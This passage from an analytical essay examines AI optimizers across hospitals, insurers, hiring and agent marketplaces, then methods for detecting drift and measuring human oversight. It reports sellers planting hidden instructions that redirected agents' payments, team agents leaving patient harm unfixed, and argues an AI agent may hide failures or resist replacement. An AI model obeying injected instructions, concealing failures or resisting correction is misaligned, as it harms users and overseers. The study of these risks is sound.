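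The blanket payment cuts also lower the income of doctors who never inflated a bill. *Administrative AI* (2026), a Peterson Health Technology Institute report on a workshop with both sides, notes that providers without AI coding tools tend to be smaller, more rural and independent. These providers can recover the lost income by buying the software, so the insurers' defence against inflated coding gives more providers a reason to adopt the tools.

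Prior authorization can grow in a similar way. PHTI puts the cost of each round of submission at $40 to $50 for the insurer and $20 to $30 for the provider. Suppose a round costs $70 in total and AI halves that. If the programs then go three rounds instead of one, the request costs $105 instead of $70, although each organization can truthfully report that its cost per round has halved. Several participants in the workshop had seen such "bot wars". One provider's review queue kept growing because "bots don't get tired of asking questions". Human impatience had previously limited the number of rounds. PHTI found that AI had not yet reduced costs across the whole system, but nobody seems to have measured how many rounds it has added.

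Patients face delays and pay a share of larger bills, and employers pay higher premiums. In September 2026 the insurers' association estimated the cost of AI coding tools at about $942 million over two years (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). Vendors say their tools correct years of incomplete records. Both claims can be true, because more accurate records still raise spending if prices stay the same.

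The gains are clearest where a request fails for clerical reasons. In a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, an automated system for approving prescriptions cut denials for missing information by 68 percent and appeals by 88 percent, by the company's own figures. AI could also help patients who have no adviser, because software that explains a denial and drafts an appeal makes appealing much easier. In private Medicare plans, people appeal 12 percent of denials of prior authorization, and 82 percent of those appeals succeed at least in part. So of every 1,000 denials, insurers reverse about 98 at least in part, and 880 are never appealed. People probably appeal their strongest cases, but if even a quarter of the unappealed denials were wrong, there would be more than twice as many uncorrected mistakes as corrected ones.

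Mello and colleagues also warn about programs that pick which denials to appeal. If such a program learns from an insurer's past decisions, it will advise against appealing wherever the insurer has been stubborn, which rewards the insurer for staying stubborn.

### Reviewers who agree with the software

The law requires many insurers to have a medical professional review each denial, but these reviewers often lack the time and independence Kelsey had. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The program that selected the claims matched tests against approved diagnoses and was much simpler than today's AI. Cigna disputed the report and said the system sped up payment for routine tests.

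Giving reviewers more time does not guarantee that they will judge independently. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were correct about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct, and about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82 to 46 percent, although they could see the scans and judge for themselves.

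An insurance reviewer may have even less to go on, because the software often prepares the summary of the case as well as the recommendation. Mello and colleagues therefore want insurers to use AI only for straightforward approvals, and to have a professional assess harder requests without an AI summary. This would save less time, but it would prevent a problem with judging reviewers by how often they are right. If the software is right in 98 cases out of 100, a reviewer who always agrees with it is also right in 98, and looks better than a careful one who corrects both errors but wrongly overrules the software three times.

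### Job applications

Applicants want to reach the shortlist, and employers want to find good people cheaply. With AI, applying takes almost no effort. In June 2025 The New York Times reported that LinkedIn was receiving about 11,000 applications a minute, 45 percent more than a year earlier. Employers who receive thousands of applications have a strong reason to let software read them.

One loss is the information that a writer's effort used to provide. A letter written for one job showed that the applicant had read the advertisement and cared about getting the job. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied cover letters on a website for freelance work. Before AI writing tools, employers paid more attention to tailored letters, and tailoring predicted who would finish the job. Tailoring stopped predicting this after the tools arrived. In the paper's model of a market without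 this signal, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) also found that language models tend to choose résumés they wrote themselves over ones written by people or other models, even when the quality is similar. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. If a person with a self-written résumé has a 20 percent chance, the same person using the employer's model has a 25 to 32 percent chance. Simple changes to the screening cut the bias by more than half, but an employer who doesn't look for it sees only well-matched applicants. The bias hurts good candidates who write their own résumés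 or use a different model, and because employers tend to share models, it can affect them at one employer after another.

A recruiter who makes the final choice is a weak safeguard if the shortlist shows the AI's recommendation. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates with simulated AI advice that favoured some racial groups. When the bias was severe, people followed the advice up to 90 percent of the time.

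Automation helps some applicants, though. In an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) found that software correcting the writing in résumés raised the chance of being hired by 8 percent, and they found no sign that employers were less satisfied with the people they hired. Employers had been overlooking able people because of poor spelling. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to a human or an AI interviewer. Human recruiters made the decisions in both groups. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to be offered a job and 17 percent more likely to be in the job a month later. Here the software gathered more information for a person to judge, whereas two programs that exchange résumés and scores mostly remove information.

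### Agents that buy and bargain

AI agents now also shop for customers and sell for businesses. A buyer's agent tries to get what its user asked for at a low price, and a seller's agent tries to close the sale. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to study how these agents interact. In the larger version, 100 customers' agents ordered meals or building work from the agents of 300 businesses. A purchase satisfied the customer only if it included everything they had asked for, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating. If it did, the customer's gain was twice the average price of the items, minus what they paid.

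The best models came close to the ideal result when the market showed them the three most suitable businesses. They did worse with an ordinary keyword search, but still better than a hypothetical customer who chose the cheapest business with the right menu without knowing about seating or parking. The improvement matters because few people would ask ten restaurants about parking, as an agent can.

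The agents compared offers poorly. They accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying quickly gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a slower one. Taking the first of several equally good offers does a buyer no harm, so the harm depends on how often a later offer would have been better. But sellers notice what wins sales, and if that is speed, a restaurant gains more from a faster agent than from better food. Customers and the slower, better restaurants then lose out. No agent in this market optimized hard. Each buyer settled for an acceptable offer, and that made speed a proxy for quality.

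When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned.

Some models also accepted whatever a seller wrote. Businesses in the experiment added fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these manipulations, but GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to businesses that used hidden instructions. All these models are now at least a year old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about today's agents. The difference between models may matter for longer, since customers cannot easily tell whether their own agent resists manipulation.

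Studies of bargaining also support this. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had agents negotiate over consumer goods and found that the choice of model strongly affected who got the better deal. Some agents spent more than their user's budget. In a tournament with more than 100,000 negotiations, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) found that warm agents, like warm people, reached more agreements. They also found that planting instructions for the other side's agent could work. This tactic has no close equivalent between people, since a human buyer who read "ignore your budget" in a supplier's letter would stop dealing with the supplier.

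Bargaining software can still reach people whom nobody had time to negotiate with. In a pilot described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2022, Walmart used a chatbot to negotiate with small suppliers that usually received standard terms from its buyers, and it reached agreement with 64 percent of them. Only Walmart's side was automated, and the suppliers could still refuse a deal.

### Diffusion of responsibility in a team

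Even agents that share a goal can leave a harm for somebody else to fix. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager split the work among eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. The agents had to catch 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000.

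No program could treat every patient with sepsis and stay within budget, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up. In the other task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract views while avoiding misinformation, which drew most of the views.

The table shows how many percentage points lower teams scored on safety than a single agent. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught in one task and the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation in the other.

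| Claude model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | about 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

The most capable model had the largest gap in one task and the smallest in the other, so a model's behaviour alone or in one kind of team is a poor guide to its behaviour in another kind of team.

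To explain the gap, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, found that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Across all the models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than a team. Among runs that were alike in these three behaviours, the difference was only 4 points, so the behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the gap. Whether anyone tried to fix the harm mattered most. Team agents tended to keep to their own module, and some saw the failure but explained it away or left it to another agent. The link was much weaker in the news task and held consistently for only one model. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its labels, although it had to support them with quotations.

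The evidence for the remedies is stronger because it comes from experiments that changed the teams. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught to 26 points above the ordinary team's. A safety document from the manager raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32. The lead alone was less reliable with two of the five models. Group chats, mutual review, safety-focused review and telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not dependably help. The important factor seems to be giving one agent both the duty and the power to act.

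### From one team to separate organizations

The tendency to leave harm to others probably carries over to agents at different organizations. In Darley and Latané's 1968 experiment, which the researchers cite, 85 percent of students who thought that only they could hear a stranger having a seizure went for help before it ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening. The students were not a team and had no manager. An agent at one company has even less reason to look beyond its own task, since it may not be able to inspect the finished product.

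Rivals check each other's work in some ways that a friendly team does not. Insurers examine claims closely because inflated ones cost them money, and hospitals contest denials for the same reason. But each side checks only what affects its own payments. If a mother's record wrongly lists severe anaemia, the insurer disputes the bill, but nobody has a financial reason to correct the record.

The remedy carries over much less well to separate organizations. A safety lead can edit any file in a shared workspace, but a hospital's agent cannot edit an insurer's rules. The nearest equivalent is an outside body with authority over both, such as a regulator. Srinivasan and colleagues' teams also wrote consulting proposals in ten further tasks, and an ethics lead outside the chain of command improved the results for Claude Opus 4.1. However, that lead still belonged to the same organization and got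 its authority from that organization.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an Australian government report published in August 2026, sorts these situations into three tiers by how much shared governance the agents have. In singular governance, one organization controls every agent and can change the whole system, as in the team experiments. In federated governance, several organizations work in a shared environment under agreed rules, as sellers on a marketplace do. In open environments, agents meet through public infrastructure with no central authority. With each tier, the controls depend less on the organization that deploys the agent and more on shared frameworks and collective action. The report identifies who could act on each risk and marks the risks that fall to nobody, but it makes no policy recommendations.

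The same group's earlier paper, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), covered only the first tier. Like Hammond and colleagues, it warned that agents that are each safe alone can fail together. Conflicting incentives add to this risk when the agents belong to separate organizations.

### Protocols and liability

Technical standards can supply some of the shared rules. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different makers exchange messages. For payments, Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol with more than 60 organizations, including Mastercard and PayPal. The protocol uses "mandates", digitally signed records of what a user has authorized. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September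 2025.

A mandate can settle whether a customer agreed to spend $200 on running shoes, but not whether the agent compared prices or believed a fake award, so it protects against theft better than against bad bargains. In health care, a US federal rule requires many insurers to offer an electronic interface by 1 January 2027 through which providers can look up prior authorization requirements and receive decisions. PHTI's participants welcomed the rule but noted that it standardizes how insurers exchange information and leaves each to define medical necessity. Of more than 5,000 procedures that need prior authorization from at least one of four major insurers, only 3 percent need it from all four.

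The law already determines which of two parties bears many losses. Under a statute that nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, rejecting the argument that the airline was not responsible for what the chatbot told him. A company that lets an AI agent negotiate is therefore generally bound by the result, so it has reason to check its own agent but much less reason to worry about the other side's customers.

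Liability is less settled for the companies that supply the software. In 2025 a US federal judge allowed older jobseekers to bring a collective claim against Workday, whose software screens applicants for many employers. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for overpaying or missing out on a job.

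Liability works worst when many small decisions add up to a large cost for people outside the transaction. When hospitals and insurers automate their dispute and an employer's premiums rise as a result, the employer has no contract with most of those hospitals and cannot identify the claim that harmed it. American law punishes false claims on federal health programs, and the insurer Aetna agreed in 2026 to pay $117.7 million to settle such allegations. But the government has to show that someone knew the claims were false or recklessly ignored the possibility, which is hard when one program wrote the note, another found the diagnosis and a clerk approved the bill.

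## Detecting drift when every institution's own indicators look healthy

A court can assign liability only after someone notices a harm, but linked institutions can do harm for years while each one's own indicators improve. This is partly because each institution measures its own proxy. A hospital's billing department tracks income per stay and an insurer tracks cost per claim, so both can report a good year while their dispute raises premiums. Institutions also rarely recheck what they receive. A promotion committee treats a paper as sound because a journal accepted it, then bases its own careful work on that assumption. Any resulting loss may fall on someone else or appear only years later.

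Small tolerances can also add up. Suppose six institutions pass a figure along a chain, and each accepts the figure it receives and keeps its own error within 5 percent. If each error is about 5 percent in a random direction, the final figure is typically 12 percent off. If all six err upwards by 5 percent, the final figure is 34 percent too high, even though every institution has passed its own checks.

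Detecting this kind of drift takes information from outside the individual institutions' dashboards, or a different use of their records.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out measure | Results on a second measure of the goal, with no reward attached | The gap between the two trends |
| Random audit | Randomly drawn cases that someone judges carefully | How well the proxy still predicts the goal |
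| Traces of gaming | Existing records | Patterns that honest records rarely contain |
| System-wide indicators | Totals across institutions, or an imagined shock | A warning, or an estimate of losses |
| Measures of human influence | Logs, surveys and planted errors | How far people still shape decisions |

### State tests and the national sample

A held-out measure is a measure of the goal with no reward attached. American states test nearly all their pupils every year and use the results to judge schools. The federal government also runs the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests a sample of about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade, usually every two years. Trained administrators give the test instead of the pupils' own teachers, each pupil answers only some of the questions, and no school gets a score, so schools have little reason to prepare for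 it.

In the 1990s Texas used its state test, the TAAS, to decide who graduated from high school and to evaluate teachers and principals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared TAAS results with those from NAEP, a national test. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the TAAS, depending on ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. The gap between black and white pupils widened slightly on NAEP, while on the TAAS it shrank until it was about half the size of the NAEP gap.

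Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the TAAS. School averages on these three tests correlated with one another at 0.71 to 0.88, but school averages on the TAAS maths test and the other maths test correlated at only 0.02. Among individual pupils, the two maths tests correlated at 0.46. So the TAAS still distinguished stronger pupils from weaker ones, but its school averages gave almost no indication of which schools were better at maths. Twenty schools from one part of the state are a small sample, though the difference between 0.02 and 0.71 is too large to be easily explained by chance.

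The researchers did not establish why the scores diverged, but they considered narrow test preparation a plausible cause, because Texas published the questions after each use and the next year's looked much the same. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (1996), Koretz, Barron and colleagues found that Kentucky teachers attributed their schools' early gains far more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge.

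Texas was an extreme case. According to Education Week (2010), a Center on Education Policy study found that in most states, scores rose on both the state test and NAEP. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) estimates from 2009 to 2024 data that state tests show more progress than NAEP by an average of 0.05 standard deviations every two years. From 2022 to 2024, state scores rose by 0.044 standard deviations while NAEP scores fell by 0.006. A state with the average gap in every two-year period from 2009 to 2019 would have reported about a quarter of a standard deviation more progress than NAEP did. Some of the extra progress may be real, because state tests can match what a state's schools teach better than a national test does.

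The check is weak for a single state. NAEP's samples are small, so a state's two-year change on NAEP is typically off by 0.047, about the size of the average gap. Reardon and colleagues could measure the gap only by combining hundreds of comparisons. CRESST (2003), a centre for research on testing, likewise concluded that comparing trends on two tests is useful only when the trends differ greatly. The comparison also stops working whenever a state changes its test or pass marks. From 2013 to 2015, when many states introduced new tests, only 17 percent of possible state trends remained comparable.

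A proxy becomes useful again once someone has measured its bias. In the model from *Two Watches*, state scores alone can estimate NAEP progress with a typical error of 0.033, once the average bias is removed and large changes are scaled back. NAEP's own sample has a typical error of 0.047, and combining the two gives 0.027, but nobody could make the correction without NAEP.

### How many cases an audit needs

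Many institutions have no equivalent of NAEP, but they can audit their own proxies. The auditor draws cases at random, has someone establish the true answer for each as carefully as possible, and calculates the correlation between the proxy and those answers. If the correlation falls from one period to the next, the proxy is becoming a less reliable measure.

Suppose the correlation falls from 0.60 to 0.55. Under bell curves, the benefit of selecting by a proxy is proportional to its correlation with the goal, so the institution loses about 8 percent of that benefit. To test for the fall, a statistician first converts each correlation r to a scale on which its sampling error hardly depends on r:

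z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

This gives 0.693 and 0.618, a difference of 0.075. With n audited cases in each period, the standard error of the difference is √(2/(n − 3)). For an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the difference must be 2.8 standard errors. That requires about 2,800 audited cases per period.

Few institutions would pay to audit that many cases. But if 100 institutions suffer the same fall and pool their results, each needs to audit only about 30. An institution that audited 30 cases by itself would have about a 6 percent chance of detecting the fall, compared with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if nothing had changed.

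Pooling works this well only for drift that the institutions share. If only ten of the 100 have drifted, the average fall is a tenth as large, so the pooled test needs a hundred times as many cases and each institution must again supply 2,800. This limitation matters less than it seems, because shared errors do not average out across institutions, while unshared ones tend to.

The cases also have to include people the institution turned away. A lender normally learns only whether the people it accepted repaid. Among the better half of applicants by score, correlations of 0.60 and 0.55 between score and repayment shrink to about 0.41 and 0.37, and detecting the difference between them takes roughly 6,100 cases. To avoid this shrinkage, the lender would have to grant loans to some randomly chosen applicants it would usually refuse, and bear the losses.

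*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) found a similar blind spot in a simulation of SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. When reviewers checked only the cases the AI flagged, just 21 jurisdictions reached the target, even if the AI found every error it could detect. When reviewers also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, 27 reached it, because some errors were of kinds the AI could not detect.

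Audits also come late when it takes years to see whether the goal was met. The default model that broke down on subprime loans made in 2004 could not be fully tested on those loans until the end of 2006.

### Traces of gaming

Records can reveal gaming even when no one measures the goal. A bunching test compares the number of cases just on either side of a cutoff with the number expected from the rest of the distribution. The worst of the New Zealand hospitals recorded so many emergency stays of exactly 360 minutes that about 46 records of stays between 360 and 369 minutes would have been enough to detect the excess, with the same risks of error as in the audit example.

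But bunching alone does not show its cause. The spike before England's four-hour limit came with fewer deaths, and the jump in loans at a credit score of 620 probably reflected a rule in lenders' software. Staff who know about the test can also avoid detection by recording 352 minutes instead of 360.

Another sign of drift is a shrinking spread. People who aim at the same measure may come to resemble one another in what it measures, as when interest rates for borrowers with the same credit score bunched together before 2007. About 700 cases per period are enough to detect a 10 percent fall in standard deviation if the data are normally distributed. But the spread also shrinks when weak performers improve, so this test would also flag a school system that taught everyone to read.

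Results on individual exam questions can be more informative than the total score. Koretz and McCaffrey (2005), in *Using IRT DIF Methods to Evaluate the Validity of Score Gains*, explored whether changes in the relative difficulty of individual questions could help separate real gains from inflated ones. If pupils improve mostly on types of question that return every year, coaching is the more likely explanation. The method requires knowing which skills teachers have been drilling. A 2003 CRESST report describes tests of survey questions meant to find this out.

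### Warnings from the whole system

Some drift appears only in totals. The credit-to-GDP gap compares a country's private debt, as a share of its GDP, with the long-run trend of that share. If every bank lends a little more against rising house prices, each bank's loans look safe while the gap widens. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, recommends the gap as a guide to when banks should build up extra capital, starting when the gap reaches 2 percentage points and rising to the full amount at 10.

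Crises are rare, so even a good indicator gives many false alarms. Suppose a country has a banking crisis every 25 years on average, and a warning is useful if it comes in the three years before a crisis. In a century, 12 years fall within those windows. If the indicator flags eight of them and a fifth of the other 88, about 18 of its 26 alarms are false. A regulator may still be right to act on the alarms if extra capital costs little compared with a crisis.

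The gap also has flaws. It can widen in a recession because GDP has fallen, and a recession is a bad time to ask banks for more capital. After a long boom, the trend has risen along with credit, so new lending can look modest.

A stress test estimates what would happen to each bank in an imagined crisis. It needs no forecast, but it covers only the dangers its designers include. In July 2010, seven of 91 banks failed a European test. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but by November the Irish state needed a rescue because of its banks. The next year's test measured capital. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed it in July and needed a bailout in October, after it lost access to short-term funding.

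People can stress-test a proxy in the same way. Any user of CDO ratings could have asked how far the ratings would fall if the assumed default rate were somewhat higher, without knowing whether defaults would rise.

### Measuring human influence

People can also lose influence over decisions while formally still making them. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began trying to measure this loss in AI-assisted decisions. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, note that no widely accepted metrics for it exist.

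AI adoption is the easiest thing to count. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that governments in 35 of 36 member countries use AI in at least one area, but this does not show whether officials decide less than before. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that programmers who let AI write all their code have not necessarily lost any power that matters. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes measuring decisions more directly, such as by the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision.

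Logs give more detail but are hard to interpret. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users of the company's coding agent let it work without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. Anthropic thinks they had switched from approving every step to stepping in when needed, although the approval figures alone would look like a loss of control. In separate data covering many customers' agents, people were involved in 87 percent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Anthropic was studying its own product and used its own AI model to classify the actions.

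*Adoption Telemetry* (2026) favours the override rate, the share of AI recommendations that people reverse. Many systems do not record it, and without it a team that approves everything unread looks successful. A rate near zero may mean that the AI is excellent or that nobody is checking. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that a high rate does not prove good oversight either, so it recommends also looking at reviewers' reasons, the time they spend and individual cases.

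Planting errors in an AI system's recommendations shows whether reviewers catch them, because the tester knows which recommendations are wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts objected to 44 percent of the altered ratings and 10 percent of the correct ones. They caught 55 percent of the largest errors and 29 percent of the smallest. Yet they revised their own ratings in 21 percent of cases where the AI was wrong and 17 percent where it was right, so their doubts had little effect on the result.

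*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends testing reviewers without the AI's help, on the kinds of cases they would face if it failed. It also recommends counting false alarms, since a reviewer who objects to everything catches every error. These test results need to be pooled too, because small samples can hide a substantial decline. With 100 planted errors a year, a test would probably detect a fall in the catch rate from 44 to 25 percent, but it would miss a fall from 44 to 35 percent about three times in four.

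*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that less than 0.01 percent of AI agents' activity at leading AI companies reaches dedicated human safety review, and that AI monitors select most of what does. The paper proposes planting flaws across all of the agents' activity and reporting the share that both monitors and people miss. According to the paper, nobody has published such a test of the human reviewers.

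*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for AI companies that automate their own research. One is the share of AI-produced work that is defective, broken down by how much human oversight it received. The paper singles out a rise in defects together with more AI involvement in high-stakes decisions as a cause for concern.

Moon and Boudreaux call a group decisive if its members can settle an outcome by agreeing. In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members are decisive, and there are ten such trios. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one trio is entirely human, though every trio still includes a person. If they take a third seat, the AI systems can decide alone. This measure makes gradual change visible, but if it covers only votes on the final decision, it misses software that picks the five options the committee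 sees. Moon and Boudreaux list such control of the agenda as a separate way for people to lose influence.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines the loss to a single person who takes advice from an AI as what they could have achieved alone minus what they can expect to achieve with the advice, judged by their original values. What the person could have achieved alone is hard to observe, and the measure leaves out changes in their values.

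In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such losses in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They searched for exchanges that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Less severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not determine why. Users rated the worrying conversations higher than average, so a company that tracked satisfaction would have seen a healthy indicator. However, according to Anthropic, users who appeared to have acted on the advice tended to rate the conversations poorly.

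### Gaming, secrecy and hindsight

People can game a check once it matters to them. NAEP has stayed useful as a check on state tests partly because no school gains from a higher score. But states care about their reputations, and Klein and colleagues cite evidence that Texas excluded a growing share of pupils with disabilities from NAEP. According to the Lexington Institute's *Can Americans Trust Their National Report Card?*, a similar dispute in Kentucky led researchers to use excluded pupils' scores on the state's own test to estimate how they would have done on NAEP. The think tank is a critic of the official conclusion, but if its account is right, officials used the state test to support the NAEP results that were meant to check it.

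Reviewers can likewise learn what planted errors look like. According to one reply to the LessWrong post, planted cases mostly cover failures the testers expect, and they miss reviewers who spot a problem but say nothing for fear of liability. Random sampling, new questions and the absence of rewards make a check harder to game, but also more expensive and easier to ignore.

Pooled data is hard to get. Companies keep their defect rates secret, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of these metrics confidentially and publish industry totals. Compulsory reporting can also produce poor data. US agencies must list their uses of AI, but Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that some offices are unsure what to report and that the lists are hard to compare over time. The pooled audit requires less data, because each institution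 shares only its correlation and number of cases for each period, not individual records. An outsider would still have to select the cases, because an institution with something to hide could choose flattering ones.

The hardest objection is that after any disaster, someone can find a series that diverged beforehand. If analysts watch 100 unrelated indicators at the 5 percent level, about five will raise an alarm in a typical period when nothing is wrong. Conclusions can also depend on the comparison chosen. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes how, in 2000, two teams at the research institute RAND reached apparently opposite conclusions about Texas from NAEP scores. One compared states after adjusting for pupils' backgrounds and found Texas ahead, while Klein and colleagues looked at gains over time and found most of them ordinary.

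Analysts can guard against this by publishing the indicator, the comparison and the threshold before they see the data. They also need a stricter threshold when they watch many indicators. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 100 indicators at about 5 percent, they must test each one at the 0.05 percent level. In the audit example, that raises the number of cases needed from 2,800 to about 6,700 for an institution working alone, or from about 30 to 70 for each of 100 institutions that pool their results.

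## Whether a web of optimizers resists correction

Detecting drift helps only if someone can then change the proxy, and a strong optimizer would probably try to stop them. If an AI agent's reward depends on a hospital's recorded waiting times, for example, it loses that reward when managers switch to another measure. An agent that plans ahead therefore has a reason to hide its failures or make itself hard to replace. A thousand hospitals, insurers and software companies may also block a correction, even without a shared plan to do so.

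*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a useful standard for judging whether a web of optimizers resists correction. Survivors are permanently disempowered only if they have lost influence and have no realistic way to regain it. People often delegate decisions without reaching that point, because they can still change the objectives and the rules.

### Christiano's scenario

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes how the ability to correct problems could disappear. Machine learning mostly works by trying many things and doing more of what succeeds, so it suits goals that are easy to measure over short periods. It can find ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but trial and error can't show whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. It can also reduce reported crime more easily than actual crime. As the technology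 improves, institutions therefore get better at easily measured goals faster than at the goals those are meant to represent.

Christiano expects people to cope for a while by improving the proxies and banning particular abuses. Eventually, he thinks, the system becomes too complex for people to fix by reasoning about it, so the fixes also come to rely on trial and error and pursue an easily measured objective. For example, an agency that checks police statistics might use software tuned to reduce complaints about them. Large attempts at reform eventually meet opposition from the "collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals".

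He doesn't explain this opposition in detail, but his examples suggest how it would work. Companies that seek profit benefit from capturing regulators, and police forces judged by complaints benefit from suppressing them. Each would resist a reform that lowered its own score. Countries that slow down would fall behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, because looking prosperous is one of the measured goals and people really would be getting richer for a time.

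The second half of Christiano's post concerns AI systems that seek influence. If people give more power to systems that seem well behaved, they also reward systems that only appear to be. Enforcement can select among firms in a similar way. Suppose 1,000 firms game a measure, 900 of them clumsily and 100 subtly, and each year an inspector closes half the remaining clumsy firms and 5 percent of the remaining subtle ones. After five years, about 28 clumsy and 77 subtle firms are left, so the number of firms gaming the measure has fallen by nearly nine-tenths. But if these firms take over the closed firms' customers, most of the industry is now gaming the measure in ways the inspector rarely catches, although no firm set out to defeat inspection.

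### Processes that continue whoever runs them

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes "robust agent-agnostic processes", which tend to reach the same result whichever agent performs each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Anyone can walk in front, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Changing the whole group's plan may be an easier way to keep one person away from the restaurant than persuading that person alone.

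His main example is the "production web". Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another and sell people plenty of cheap goods, so courts that judge competition by its effect on consumers find little harm. By the time people want to shut the companies down, doing so would mean fighting both the companies and everyone who depends on them. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

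Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks keep pace by automating, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or fall behind. Each version ends the same way because competition acts as a control loop in which faster producers replace slower ones, whichever companies they are. Closing or reforming one company would leave the loop running, so besides making individual AI systems safer, Critch wants to reduce competitive pressure and find more cooperative ways for companies to interact.

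Critch doesn't treat these processes as agents, and he thinks some of them protect people. The matching endings are weak evidence, however, because he wrote them all. They illustrate how the outcome could stay the same when the details change, but whether real competition is that robust depends on how much it can be restrained.

### Economy, culture and state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need human work. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have stayed near 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less responsive to their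 citizens. If AI did most of the work, every state might become less responsive in the same way.

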